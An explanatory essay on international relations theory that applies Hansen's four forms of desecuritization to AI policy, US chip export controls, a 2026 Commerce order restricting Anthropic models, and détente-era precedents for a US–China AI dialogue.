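# Hansen's four forms of desecuritization applied to AI risk and US–China relations

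## What securitization and desecuritization mean, and where Hansen's four forms come from

In international relations, securitization is the process in which someone presents an issue as a threat to survival and an audience therefore accepts measures that normal politics would rule out. Desecuritization is the reverse process, in which an issue moves out of emergency politics and back into ordinary argument over laws and budgets. Both terms belong to the Copenhagen School, a group of scholars around Ole Wæver and Barry Buzan. The school's main statement of the theory is *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), by Buzan, Wæver and Jaap de Wilde. In the article *Reconstructing desecuritisation* (2011, in print 2012), the Danish political scientist Lene Hansen distinguished four forms of desecuritization: change through stabilization, replacement, rearticulation and silencing.

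The theory is relevant to artificial intelligence (AI) because a government can take the hazards of AI systems seriously without treating them, or the rival country that builds them, as grounds for secrecy and exceptional powers. It can also end the emergency measures without addressing the hazards. Which of these happens between the United States and China depends partly on how AI stops being treated as a security issue, and Hansen's four forms distinguish the ways this can happen.

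### Security as a speech act

In *Securitization and Desecuritization* (1995), Wæver starts from an idea in the philosophy of language, that some utterances do something instead of describing something. A person who says "I promise" has thereby promised, and the same goes for placing a bet or naming a ship. Wæver holds that "security" works the same way. When a representative of the state says the word, that person moves a development into a special area and claims the right to use whatever means it takes to block that development. Wæver sets aside whether the danger is real.

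The claim has force because a security problem, as Wæver defines it, is a development that could undercut a state's political order and so change the premises of every other question. If the state falls, for example, the debate over its pension system ends too. The threat therefore takes priority, and whoever is in charge of meeting it can demand to act without the usual constraints. Wæver traces this reasoning to war, which tests whether a state is still sovereign, and argues that the same reasoning can apply in fields where no army is involved.

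The attacks of 11 September 2001 illustrate the parts of the theory. The administration of George W. Bush was the *securitizing actor*, the one making the claim. The *referent object*, which is whatever the actor says is under threat, was the American state and its people. The *audience*, whose agreement the actor needs, was Congress and the voters. Scheerder (2012), in *Threat Perception Politics*, recounts the *emergency measures* that followed the deaths of nearly 3,000 people. The United States declared a Global War on Terror and invaded Afghanistan that October, and Congress passed the PATRIOT Act, which gave the federal government several new powers. Scheerder compares the attacks with Hurricane Katrina, which killed 1,954 people in 2005 by the Louisiana health department's count but did not lead the United States to declare a global war. The comparison is a bit rough, since a hurricane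 has no attacker who might strike again, but it shows that a death toll alone doesn't determine whether an issue becomes a security issue.

The audience matters more in the later theory than it did at the start. In 1995 Wæver wrote that something is a security problem when elites declare it to be one, although he already allowed that the declaration might fail. In the later version, elites must persuade an audience. E-International Relations' introduction to the theory describes decision-makers trying to convince an audience to lift an issue above politics. Until the audience agrees, they have made only a *securitizing move*. If Congress had voted down the PATRIOT Act, the administration's case for it would have remained a securitizing move.

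Hansen is uneasy about how free this agreement is. Securitization brings a right to withhold information from the public, so an audience that accepts the claim may be unable to find out later that it should withdraw its consent. For this reason, she calls acceptance a leap of faith.

### The scale from non-politicized to securitized

The 1998 book places public issues on a scale. An issue is *non-politicized* when the state does not deal with it and it is not a matter of public debate and decision. It is *politicized* when it is part of public policy and requires government decisions or spending. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) adds that politicized issues are handled within the normal rules of the legal and political system, typically in the open, where people can contest them. An issue is *securitized* when the claim of an urgent threat to survival has taken it outside those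 rules. Terrorism was politicized whenever police forces, courts and budget committees handled it as part of their usual work, and the War on Terror moved it to the securitized end of the scale.

Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde describe securitization both as a more extreme version of politicization and as its opposite. Hansen's account of politicization helps explain how it can be both. To politicize an issue, she writes, is to claim that it matters to the whole society and to open it to debate. Securitization makes a stronger claim of importance but closes the debate.

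Real cases do not fit the scale so neatly. Congress passed the PATRIOT Act by an ordinary vote, but the powers the law conferred were exceptional. A good deal of securitization in democracies happens this way, without anyone suspending the constitution.

### Threats to something larger than a state

In 1995 Wæver insisted that the concept of security refers to the state, and that no real tradition of thinking about security existed in any other terms. He later broadened this view. Buzan and Wæver (2009), in *Macrosecuritisation and security constellations*, noted that their theory had concentrated on a middle level, where states and similar groups treat one another as friends or enemies. One reason was that actors have trouble finding an audience for threats to anything as small as a single person or as large as the whole international system. To cover what happens above the middle level,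 they added the idea of *macrosecuritization*, which means securitization on behalf of something larger than a state, such as a bloc or humanity. The Cold War is the standard example, and Hansen regards the War on Terror as the only later candidate to replace it.

Humanity has proved a difficult referent object. In *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024) write that none of the many attempts to macrosecuritize nuclear weapons and climate change has succeeded so far. Scholars disagree about why. Nathan Sears, in a dissertation whose abstract appears on the Effective Altruism Forum page *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, found that the central cause is relations among the great powers, whose consensus or rivalry determines whether states take extraordinary action for the survival of humankind. Uchaev and Kvartalnov think the existing explanations are ad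 hoc and instead examine how talk of extinction presents humanity's time as finite.

In his 1995 chapter, Wæver suggests a further difficulty, which he credits to Buzan. The field of security developed around contests of will, in which one side tries to override another's sovereignty. Environmental damage can be just as serious, but it is mostly unintentional, so the field's habits fit it poorly. The same would be true of an accident with an AI system.

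Sears and Wæver also differ on whether more securitization is desirable. Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, describe how Sears took the Copenhagen School's grammar, in which a threat to a valued object justifies exceptional means, and applied it to humanity as a whole. Sears thinks states too rarely treat threats to humanity this way, whereas Wæver's slogan was "less security, more politics!"

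### Why nobody can declare a threat over

In their 1998 book, Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde defined desecuritization as taking an issue out of "emergency mode" and returning it to the ordinary bargaining of politics. On their scale, this is a move from securitized to politicized. Wæver had developed the idea from détente, the easing of tension between the Cold War blocs, and he generally preferred desecuritization to securitization.

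Hansen, following Wæver, argues that announcing that a threat has passed cannot desecuritize an issue. Her example of such an announcement is "I hereby declare this issue to no longer be a threat". A president who said this about terrorism would be exercising the authority to rule on what threatens the nation, and would confirm that terrorism calls for such rulings. The next president would be free to rule the other way.

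Wæver gives the reasoning behind this in his chapter, where he denies that security and insecurity are opposites. As he uses the words, security means there is a security problem and someone has taken measures against it, while insecurity means there is a security problem and no response. People who have stopped seeing something as a security problem do not call themselves secure from it, because the question no longer comes up. So a president who announces victory over terrorism moves the country from insecurity to security, which may be very welcome, but terrorism remains something the country has to be secure against. Wæver writes that the only way to change this is to move away from security terms altogether.

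Hansen says that desecuritization results from speech acts, but that no particular act performs it in the way that saying "I promise" makes a promise. She also rejects the idea that it happens in two steps, where everyone first agrees that the other side is harmless and then stops talking about security. The new way of speaking and dealing with the other side itself makes that side less threatening. In the case of terrorism, this would mean that for years prosecutors try suspects in ordinary courts, officials describe a bombing as a crime, and legislators haggle over police budgets, until nobody thinks of doing it otherwise.

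A drop in alarming language is weak evidence, for the same reason, that an issue is no longer treated as a security matter. Some securitizations are so well established in institutions that no one needs to argue for them any more. Passengers queue for airport screening, for example, without ministers having to remind them of the threat. Hansen adds that politicians may soften their language on purpose. They might stop calling immigrants a threat and say instead that these people would be better off with help in their own part of the world, while border controls work as before. Judging whether an issue has left security therefore requires looking at practices as well as speeches.

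### How Hansen sorted the studies

By the time Hansen wrote, scholars had applied desecuritization to such different things that their use of the word seemed to her unsystematic and even contradictory. Bülent Aras and Rabia Polat used it for Turkey's improved relations with Syria and Iran, while northern Iraq was becoming a new security issue for Turkey. Kristian Åtland used it for the Murmansk Initiative of 1987, in which Mikhail Gorbachev tried to take non-military issues off the Soviet security agenda and return them to normal politics, with no new threat in their place. Megan MacKenzie used it for a harm done to women who had fought in Sierra Leone's war. After the war, international agencies and their local partners described these women as victims and camp followers, and they missed out on the funding that male ex-combatants received.

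Hansen does not rule on which of these scholars had the word right. She looks at what each study takes for granted about politics, and sorts the studies by two questions that she draws from the work of Michael C. Williams, another theorist of security. One concerns the status of enmity. Carl Schmitt, the German jurist, held that a political community cannot exist without a distinction between friend and enemy, and so it matters whether the enemy stays, changes or ceases to be one when an issue leaves security. The other concerns the public sphere, which Hansen understands with some help from Hannah Arendt as a place where people appear before each other as equals, debate and act together. Here the question is whether the issue ever arrives in such a place. She ends up with four forms:

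- **Change through stabilization**: the parties drop security language about an issue and recognize each other as legitimate, while the larger conflict between them persists.
- **Replacement**: one issue leaves the security agenda while another takes its place.
- **Rearticulation**: an issue passes into ordinary politics because someone offers a political solution to the threat or grievance underneath it.
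- **Silencing**: an issue or a group disappears from security discourse without entering political debate.

Terrorism could in principle have left the American agenda through any of the four forms. In 2011, Hansen thought the War on Terror might be receding through the claim that Iraq and then Afghanistan were stable enough for local forces to take over. This was not stabilization in her sense, because it involved no acceptance of al-Qaeda. It would have been replacement if a hostile state had taken al-Qaeda's place as the chief enemy, rearticulation if a settlement had removed the grievances behind the attacks, and silencing if officials had merely stopped mentioning prisoners they still held.

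Hansen does not arrange the four forms in a grid based on the two questions, and they would not fit one neatly, since replacement mostly concerns what happens to the enemy and silencing mostly concerns what happens to the debate. She built the list from the existing literature. Silencing fits the 1998 definition poorly because the issue never reaches the political sphere. Hansen says at one point that it might be best to keep the word desecuritization for moves into politics, and later that silencing stretches the theory more than any other form. Rita Floyd had proposed solving this by recognizing two outcomes of desecuritization, one politicized and one depoliticized. This wider usage is more helpful for AI because a danger stops being a security issue whether it moves from emergency into public debate or is forgotten, and the theory should have a name for both.

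Hansen claims that, at least for the moment, scholars are unlikely to find an instance of desecuritization that her four forms cannot cover. This claim is about the literature as it stood in 2011. The cases she places under the four forms concern borders, minorities, foreign relations, trafficked women and former soldiers, and none concerns a technology. She invites others to look for cases that blur the forms or add to them.

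### Three levels, of which one can be checked

Each form can mean three different things, which Hansen separates into levels, and mixing them up causes much confusion. At level one, a form is a theory's basic view of what politics is and could become. At level two, it describes the course of a particular case. At level three, it raises political and normative questions, such as whether it is right to stabilize a regime one considers illegitimate.

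Replacement shows the difference. Andreas Behnke, building on Schmitt, takes the level-one position that when one threat fades another will follow, because communities need enemies. The claim that Turkey's security agenda dropped Syria and took up northern Iraq is at level two, and one can test it against speeches, budgets and troop movements. Hansen says that level-one positions cannot meaningfully be tested in this way, because they concern what is possible as well as what has happened. If no new enemy appears, a follower of Behnke can always reply that it has yet to arrive, or that it is in some other part of society.

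This may be a little too strong. Hansen herself cites the settlement of the Danish-German border after the 1920 referendum, where neither minority went on to securitize its identity again, as a sign that deeper change is possible. The case seems to be evidence against the claim that replacement is inevitable, but it doesn't refute it, because nobody has specified how long to wait for a new enemy or whose enemy would count. Facts also matter at level three, but they can't settle the question alone. MacKenzie can document that the women in Sierra Leone lost funding, but calling this a wrong still requires a judgment about fairness.

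A person can also hold different views at different levels. Someone may believe that communities always need an enemy and still accept that a given dispute has been fully settled. Hansen allows for this combination, in which settling one issue creates the need for a new threat elsewhere.

### Forms and strategies

Hansen calls the four forms ideal types, meaning simplified models to compare with real cases, which rarely match them exactly. A single case may combine two or more forms. For example, a government might settle one quarrel with a rival, let another fade from public discussion, and turn its military's attention to a new enemy within a few years.

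A form of desecuritization can occur without anyone intending it, so the forms are not necessarily strategies, though Hansen comes close to treating them that way when she discusses depoliticization as a possible "strategic time-out" for an issue that keeps sliding back into emergency. Wæver's account of Eastern Europe illustrates the difference. The Western politicians who pursued détente wanted to get the governments in the East to apply the security label to fewer things. In 1989 the label stopped working for another reason. The ruling elites had lost confidence in themselves, and when the final crisis came nobody wanted to take charge and call the others to order. Wæver believes that the Western strategy had softened these regimes beforehand, but he doesn't claim that it brought about the collapse.

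We can identify the form of desecuritization by comparing how officials spoke and acted before and after the change. To call it a strategy, we also need evidence of what they were trying to do, such as instructions, minutes or memoirs. If American presidents mention terrorism less often than they once did, they may have decided to calm the public, they may have found something else to worry about, or their speechwriters may have lost interest in the subject.

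## The two threats in AI politics and how to classify a change in them

Politicians and scientists who warn about AI often have different dangers in mind. Some think another country's AI will leave their own country at its mercy, a claim called the *rivalry threat* here. Others think an AI system could do great harm whichever country built it, through an accident, misuse or loss of human control. This claim is the *AI hazard*. A government can stop treating one threat as an emergency without changing how it treats the other, so it only makes sense to apply Hansen's forms to AI once it is clear which threat has changed.

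### Who makes each claim, and to whom

In the United States, those who raise the rivalry threat mostly work on national security. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) counted 696 references to China in the 2019 interim report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the president and Congress. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which also advises Congress, recommended a program like the Manhattan Project to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across most kinds of intellectual work. The referent object in these reports is the American state. In a 2024 essay, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee who founded an AI investment firm, widened it to the "free world", with the United States as its representative. The audience is Congress and the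 president, because they can grant the money and the powers. For export controls, it also includes allies whose companies make chips and chipmaking machines.

In China, the speaker is the central government. Zeng (2021), in *Securitization of Artificial Intelligence in China*, argued that Beijing was presenting AI as a security matter to mobilize local governments, companies, intellectuals and the general public. The country's technological standing, an old source of anxiety, and the security of the regime seemed to be at stake. Zeng (2025) found that American success had become a primary source of anxiety among Chinese strategists, who talked more about catching up with the United States than about overtaking it. The Wire China went further, arguing early in Donald Trump's second term that China did not appear to be racing toward AGI. If so, part of the American rivalry threat came from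 a misreading of China, but it could still justify emergency measures because an audience can accept a mistaken claim.

Scientists have done the most to present AI as a hazard. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, issued longer warnings from Oxford, Beijing and Venice. The referent object is humanity, and the audience is governments everywhere. Governments also make this claim, but usually about the danger to their own populations. President Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 listed dangers in biotechnology, cybersecurity and critical infrastructure. For China, MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) draws on speeches by Xi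 Jinping and Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit that wants to stop the development of superhuman AI.) China also has an AI safety body, the China AI Safety and Development Association. In *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) call its founding a pivotal moment for the country's governance of the most advanced AI.

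People who write about an adversary seem to want quite different things from the government than people who write about a catastrophe. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells labeled passages in 25 American texts by theme and counted which themes appeared together. "Adversary" appeared with "militarization" 18 times and with "regulation" once. "Catastrophic" appeared with "regulation" 19 times and never with "militarization". These are raw counts, so long documents weigh more than short ones, and the researchers use them to make a slightly different distinction.

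China's concern that a chatbot might endanger its ideology and regime fits neither label well. *ChatGPT as a security threat* (Zeng, 2025) describes how the American chatbot raised this concern in Beijing, along with the fear of losing ground in the technological competition, which is the rivalry threat. A Chinese chatbot could pose the same danger to ideology and the regime, so the concern doesn't depend on a foreign rival. But the scientists who warn of accidents and loss of control would not count an accurate answer about a forbidden subject as a hazard, because the chatbot has not malfunctioned. The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so it is easy to misread an official who uses it.

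### What governments have done about each threat

The main exceptional measures against the rivalry threat are US export controls on advanced chips. In August 2022 the Commerce Department told the chipmaker Nvidia by letter that it needed a license to sell its best AI chips to China. That October the department issued a general rule, which also covered machines for making advanced chips and stopped Americans from helping certain Chinese factories without a license. The rule took effect within days, and the public could comment only afterward. Officials said China used this kind of computing power to build advanced weapons, plan military operations and abuse human rights. They did not cite the risk of accidents or loss of control as a reason for the rule.

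Export licensing is an old and legal practice, but these controls were exceptional in their breadth because they applied to a whole country and to chips with mainly civilian uses. Kot (2025), in *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race*, offers an explanation centered on *dual-use distinguishability*, or how easily a state can tell a technology's military applications from its civilian ones. When it can't tell them apart, a cautious state has reason to treat a rival's commercial progress as military progress. The Biden and Trump administrations have both revised the chip controls since 2022, and Trump has allowed some chip exports as trade, but the system of controls remains.

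Measures against the AI hazard have mostly been ordinary. Biden's order required developers of models above a certain threshold to report their training methods and test results. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells point out that drug and aircraft makers have comparable duties, which governments can impose without declaring an emergency. They think securitization would probably be needed for a government or an international agency to register, monitor and control every AI model above some level of capability.

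The nearest thing to an emergency measure came on June 12, 2026, when the Commerce Department ordered the AI company Anthropic to cut off every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, from its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fable 5 was a public product with guardrails against misuse in areas such as hacking. Mythos 5 was the same underlying model without some of those guardrails, and only selected users could get it. The order covered Anthropic's foreign employees, and the company responded by switching both models off for all customers.

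Like the PATRIOT Act, the order was both lawful and exceptional. It was an "is informed" letter, which notifies one company that it needs a license for a particular export. Commerce had sent such letters before, to Nvidia among others, but Just Security called the breadth of this one unprecedented. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* described the order as the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model, meaning one of the most advanced. The Harvard Law Review stressed that a secret letter, sent without warning, had in effect withdrawn a technology worldwide. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, later told a House committee that the decision had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one.

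The threat the order was meant to counter is less clear. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Commerce cited national security authorities in its letter but gave no details of its concern. Gold (2026), in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, reported that the government acted after a partner, later identified as Amazon, claimed to have found a jailbreak that would bypass Fable's guardrails and give it the abilities of Mythos. That is an AI hazard, specifically one of misuse. Anthropic thought it was a small one because the demonstration it reviewed had found only a few minor, known flaws that other public models could also find.

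Yet the order sorted users by nationality. An American criminal can use a jailbreak as well as a foreign criminal can, and under the terms of the order Americans could have kept their access. When Commerce partly reversed itself on June 26, it wrote that it had evaluated "diversion risks", as Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported. In export control, diversion means that goods end up with people who should not have them. LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access* presented the affair as an escalation of efforts to hold back the AI of foreign adversaries. Officials may have feared that a rival state would exploit the jailbreak, or they may have used the fastest power they had, in which case the order focused on foreigners because that power does. The public record fits either explanation.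 The safest description is that officials cited an AI hazard and responded with a tool they had developed for the rivalry.

Commerce lifted the order on June 30, eighteen days after issuing it, while the chip controls stayed. A government can therefore end an emergency measure against a misuse hazard without easing its treatment of China. It could also ease its treatment of China while keeping its measures against misuse. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells imagine a government that makes developers limit their models' biology capabilities and tightens the screening of DNA orders to keep someone from making a biological weapon. That government would have the same reason to keep these rules if it were on excellent terms with China.

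Some measures work against both threats. If Washington made AI companies protect their model weights (the files that contain a trained model) to stop China from copying them, criminals would also find it harder to steal them. This example also comes from Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, who use it to argue that policies motivated by rivalry sometimes benefit everyone. Because one measure can work against both threats, we can't tell from its effects which threat prompted it. We have to look at the reasons officials gave, and the June order shows that even these may not identify the threat.

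### How researchers have studied the language, and the missing audience

Three studies have applied securitization theory to official writing about AI. They provide good evidence that people made securitizing moves, but much weaker evidence that an audience accepted them.

Zeng's study of official Chinese discourse is now mainly of historical interest, since it appeared before ChatGPT and the chip controls. Zeng thought security language helped Beijing convince domestic actors, but might also push China toward an inward-looking techno-nationalism and so damage the AI industry it was meant to promote. Official texts can show what Beijing wanted these actors to do, but not why they did it. A provincial government that announced an AI fund may have believed in the threat, or may have wanted Beijing's approval and money.

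Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells drew their 25 texts from American government bodies, from scientific organizations and experts, and from CNN and *The New York Times*. They used thirty labels, some taken from the theory and others added after a first reading. They counted the labels and then interpreted the passages where important labels appeared together. Their main finding is that the government talks about AI security in two ways, which they call grammars. In the *threat* grammar, someone or something is about to do direct harm, and this justifies secrecy and unconstrained action. In the *risk* grammar, certain conditions could lead to harm, and this justifies precautions such as safety margins. Regulation made up about 20% of the labeled passages in Biden's order and 3% in the National Security Commission's report. Militarization made up under 2% in the order and nearly 11% in the report.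 Two of the 25 texts used neither grammar and treated AI as ordinary politics.

Speakers can describe the same danger in either the threat grammar or the risk grammar. The Center for AI Safety's statement concerns the AI hazard but uses the threat grammar, whereas the scientists of the International Dialogues described the same hazard mostly in the risk grammar and asked for research and international rules. To desecuritize AI, Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells recommend moving from threat to risk and eventually from risk to ordinary politics. A government that has taken only the first step may appear to have desecuritized AI when it has adopted a calmer kind of security policy. The two researchers also warn that risk talk can make insecurity feel permanent.

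They also suspect that the grammar depends on who is president, since most of the threat-based documents came from Trump's first term and most of the risk-based ones from Biden's. They call this inconclusive, and Trump's 2020 order on the federal government's own use of AI doesn't fit the pattern. The texts also predate Trump's second term, so they can't show how his administration talks now. A larger gap is the lack of evidence about the audience. By the article's own definition, an issue is securitized only when the portrayal of a threat has persuaded its audience, and all 25 texts are portrayals. The press articles don't fill this gap, because the researchers chose them for amplifying security talk, not as a sample of what the public believed.

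Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, compared policy texts from the European Union, the United States and China for the years 2023 to 2025, including the EU's AI Act, Biden's order and China's Global AI Governance Initiative. They passed a window of 15 words along the texts and recorded which terms fell into it together. To find terms with a special affinity, they used a measure called normalized pointwise mutual information, or NPMI. If p(x) and p(y) are the shares of windows that contain each term, and p(x,y) is the share that contains both, then

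NPMI = log [ p(x,y) / (p(x) p(y)) ] / −log p(x,y)

The value is 0 when two terms appear together only as often as chance would predict and 1 when they always appear together. The term most strongly associated with "safety" was "health" in the European texts (0.52) and "robustness" in the American ones (0.38). For *anquan* in the Chinese texts, it was "stability" (0.24). Guo and Zhang conclude that the three governments regulate different things under the same name. Europe certifies a product, the United States tries to make a system reliable, and China keeps social infrastructure in order. They think this would obstruct coordination even between governments that sincerely wanted it.

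The American result looks weak. In the paper's published counts, "robustness" and the next term on the list, "reliability", each appear in 15 windows, which is the number a 15-word window produces when a word occurs once. So the American link between safety and engineering may come from a single sentence. The other two results rest on more evidence, with 975 windows for "health" in Europe and 135 for "stability" in China.

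None of the most central terms in the three networks refers to a rival state, so the comparison is mostly about how governments regulate AI at home, and we can learn little from it about the rivalry threat. On acceptance, Guo and Zhang start from the premise that the major powers have securitized AI, and ask why those powers' rules still differ. But certification, filing requirements and sector-by-sector risk management look a lot like what the Copenhagen School calls politicization. Guo and Zhang also acknowledge that officials may not enforce what the texts prescribe.

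To find out whether an audience has accepted a claim, one has to look at what it did. Max (2025) argues in *High vs. Low AGI* that American attempts to present Europe's reliance on Chinese AI hardware as a security threat depend for their success on European companies, publics and policymakers, many of whom have commercial ties to protect and good experiences with the products. In the case of the chip controls, Japan and the Netherlands restricted their own exports of chipmaking machines in 2023, which suggests that they accepted the American claim, although they may also have given in to pressure.

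### Whether the theory fits China

Securitization theory was developed in liberal democracies, where an emergency suspends rules that otherwise protect open debate. China's leaders face fewer such rules, so it is less clear what they gain by calling something a security threat. The Finnish political scientist Juha Vuori addresses this problem in *Illocutionary Logic and Strands of Securitization* (2008), using China as his example. Vuori argues that authoritarian governments also need legitimacy, because nobody can run a country by coercion alone, and that they can use security language to justify departing from their own procedures. In his account, the audience is whoever can grant what the speaker wants, which may be the public or a few senior officials.

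Vuori distinguishes several reasons a speaker may use security language: to get an issue onto the agenda, to deter an opponent, to justify something the government has done or is about to do, or to keep subordinates in line. Zeng's account of Chinese AI policy fits this well, because Beijing needed local officials and companies to put effort into AI, even though it did not need permission to support it.

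The concept of securitization works for China, but desecuritization is harder to recognize there. Hansen looks for open debate among equals, but in China an issue that is no longer treated as a security matter usually goes to ministries, state experts and companies, which bargain largely in private. To an outsider this can look like silencing. It seems reasonable to use a weaker test than Hansen's and check whether people with different interests can still contest the policy somewhere. They sometimes can, as when the Cyberspace Administration of China published draft rules for generative AI in April 2023, invited comments, and issued a softer version in July.

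Even then, a softer rule may not last. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) describes how China has alternated between prioritizing control and growth since 2017, depending on how it sees its own technological and economic position. If leaders relax a rule because the economy needs help, they may tighten it again when the economy recovers, without having changed their minds about the threat.

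### Five questions for classifying a change

Five questions are enough to classify most changes in AI policy as one of Hansen's four forms, or to establish that no issue has left the realm of security. Hansen did not propose these questions, which adapt her framework to AI.

1. Which threat is changing, the rivalry threat or the AI hazard?
2. Have governments lifted, kept or added exceptional measures?
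3. Do officials still treat the other side as an enemy?
4. Does the issue go to public bargaining, give way to another threat or drop out of sight?
5. Does work on the AI hazard continue?

The question about measures is there because officials can soften their language and keep every control in force, as in Hansen's example of immigration.

An analyst can identify the form of desecuritization by asking whether the rivals still treat each other as enemies and what happens to the issue. If they stop treating each other as enemies but keep competing, that suggests change through stabilization. Public bargaining over the issue suggests rearticulation. If a new threat takes the issue's place, that suggests replacement, and if the issue simply disappears, that suggests silencing.

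The last question usually doesn't affect which form a change is classified as. It is on the list because two governments could stop treating each other's AI as an emergency and also stop testing their own systems for dangerous behavior.

The end of the June 2026 order is a simple example. Judging by the jailbreak the government cited, the threat was an AI hazard. Commerce lifted the exceptional measure, but less formal arrangements replaced it. In a June 26 letter quoted by Axios, the department said Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for the models. The White House had also asked OpenAI to restrict its upcoming GPT-5.6 to a small number of approved partners, and OpenAI replied that this should not become the long-term default. Officials' view of China did not change, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the work with Anthropic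 would strengthen American leadership in AI. The issue moved mainly into private talks between Anthropic and the government about risks that neither disclosed. Congress got to ask about it in July, after the order had been lifted. Work on the hazard continued, since the talks were about safeguards.

Together, these answers don't match any of the four forms. Lutnick determined that appropriate safeguards were in place, which amounts to ruling that the threat is under control. In Wæver's terms, this is a move from insecurity to security, and Commerce can still send another letter. If Congress had instead decided in public when the government may block a model and on what evidence, as Anthropic had asked in its statement, the issue would have moved to public bargaining, and the case would have begun to look like rearticulation.

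## Change through stabilization, from détente to the US–China AI dialogue

Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026, and their governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and to open a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. Neither government offered to give up the AI race. Of Hansen's four forms, change through stabilization fits this case best, because it describes rivals who stay rivals but stop treating some of their dealings as matters of survival. This classification is an interpretation, since neither government uses Hansen's terms, and the record only partly supports it.

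### Wæver's argument for living with a conflict

Wæver worked out the reasoning behind this form in the late 1980s, before he coined the word desecuritization. As Hansen recounts in *Reconstructing desecuritisation*, Wæver was looking for a way for dissidents and social movements in Eastern Europe to change their societies without provoking a crackdown. A communist government that felt besieged by the West could call a strike or a petition an enemy operation, but one that felt secure would find that harder to claim and might not want to.

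He began from the pessimistic premise that the East–West conflict was "not a conflict to be solved", at least for the foreseeable future, so any change had to come while the conflict went on. Governments would accept change only if they believed that the adversary recognized their position, so each side had to assure the other that it was not trying to bring the other down. This assurance required a stable "fundamental structure". In the passages Hansen quotes, Wæver doesn't give a reason for this last step, but a plausible one is that a government has little reason to rely on its rival's promises if it expects the balance to turn against it soon.

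In this argument, the division of Europe into two armed blocs had to stay fixed, while life within and between the blocs, such as trade, travel and protest, could become freer. Without this distinction, the argument can look circular, because stability seems to be both the cause of détente and its result. Wæver wanted to turn the conflict into nonviolent, "non-security" competition, with more and more contacts becoming purely economic, social or political.

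This reasoning yields four conditions to look for in a case:

- Neither side expects to win the conflict or settle it soon.
- Each side recognizes the other as a legitimate party with security interests of its own.
- Both regard the basic balance between them as steady.
- Some dealings that governments used to treat as security matters pass to ordinary officials and procedures.

Hansen explicitly says that recognition is needed, and the rest follows from Wæver. If the two sides move none of their dealings to ordinary procedures, nothing has been desecuritized and they only have a stalemate.

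Even when a case meets all of these conditions, desecuritization can be reversed. Hansen's example is the Hungarian minorities in Central Europe, an issue that seemed to have gone away after the Cold War. In early 2011 Hungary granted citizenship to thousands of ethnic Hungarians in neighboring countries, and Slovakia took this as nationalism or even a claim on its territory. On one reading, the issue had merely receded into the background and would stay there only as long as both sides kept accommodating each other.

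### What détente built, and what outlasted it

By the early 1970s, the United States and the Soviet Union could each destroy the other even after suffering a first strike, and neither could change this by building more weapons. In Moscow in May 1972, Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the first agreements from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT). These limited each country to two missile defense sites and froze the number of long-range missile launchers for five years. The two leaders also signed a statement of principles in which they recognized each other's security interests on the basis of equality, which comes close to Wæver's idea of recognition.

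The Incidents at Sea agreement, signed the same week, attracted less attention. American and Soviet warships had been shadowing and harassing each other for years, and in 1967 they had collided in the Sea of Japan. The agreement required captains to keep clear of the other side's formations, use agreed signals and refrain from simulating attacks. Naval officers from the two countries would meet every year to go over complaints. The agreement did not limit any weapons, but the meetings let officers discuss a near-collision as bad seamanship, when previously either government could have called it a provocation.

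In 1971 the two governments had also promised to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unauthorized incident that might set off a nuclear weapon. That agreement is the closest precedent for the AI incident channel.

The Helsinki Final Act, which 35 states signed in 1975, extended détente to the whole of Europe. The Soviet Union gained acceptance of the postwar borders, its main goal, and in return accepted commitments on human rights and advance notice of large military exercises. Dissidents in Moscow and Prague soon organized to hold their governments to the human rights commitments, and the governments arrested many of them. Wæver's mechanism worked unevenly at best, because a regime that had won recognition abroad could still regard its own citizens as a threat.

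Détente broke down around 1979. The Soviet Union had been deploying new medium-range missiles aimed at Western Europe, and in December NATO decided to station American missiles there in response. Later that month Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan. President Jimmy Carter asked the Senate to postpone its vote on SALT II, which he had signed in June, and the treaty never entered into force. He also restricted grain sales and led a boycott of the Moscow Olympics.

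Some arrangements between the two sides outlasted the breakdown of détente. The navies kept up their yearly meetings with little interruption, the hotline stayed open, and both governments more or less observed the SALT II limits until 1986. The meetings and the hotline were narrow in scope, cheap to run, and useful to both sides even when relations were bad. This suggests an AI incident channel might outlive the friendly phase in which Trump and Xi created it.

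Recent experience with China suggests more caution. In August 2022, after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, Beijing canceled several military channels with the United States, including talks on safety at sea, which did not resume until 2024. Beijing has treated such channels as favors it can withdraw.

### The AI record from Lima to Shenzhen

American and Chinese officials held one round of talks on AI during Biden's presidency, in Geneva in May 2024. That November, in Lima, Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments reported this in their accounts of the meeting. The agreement couldn't be verified and probably ruled out something neither military wanted to do, so neither side gave up much by making it, but it did set a precedent for later talks.

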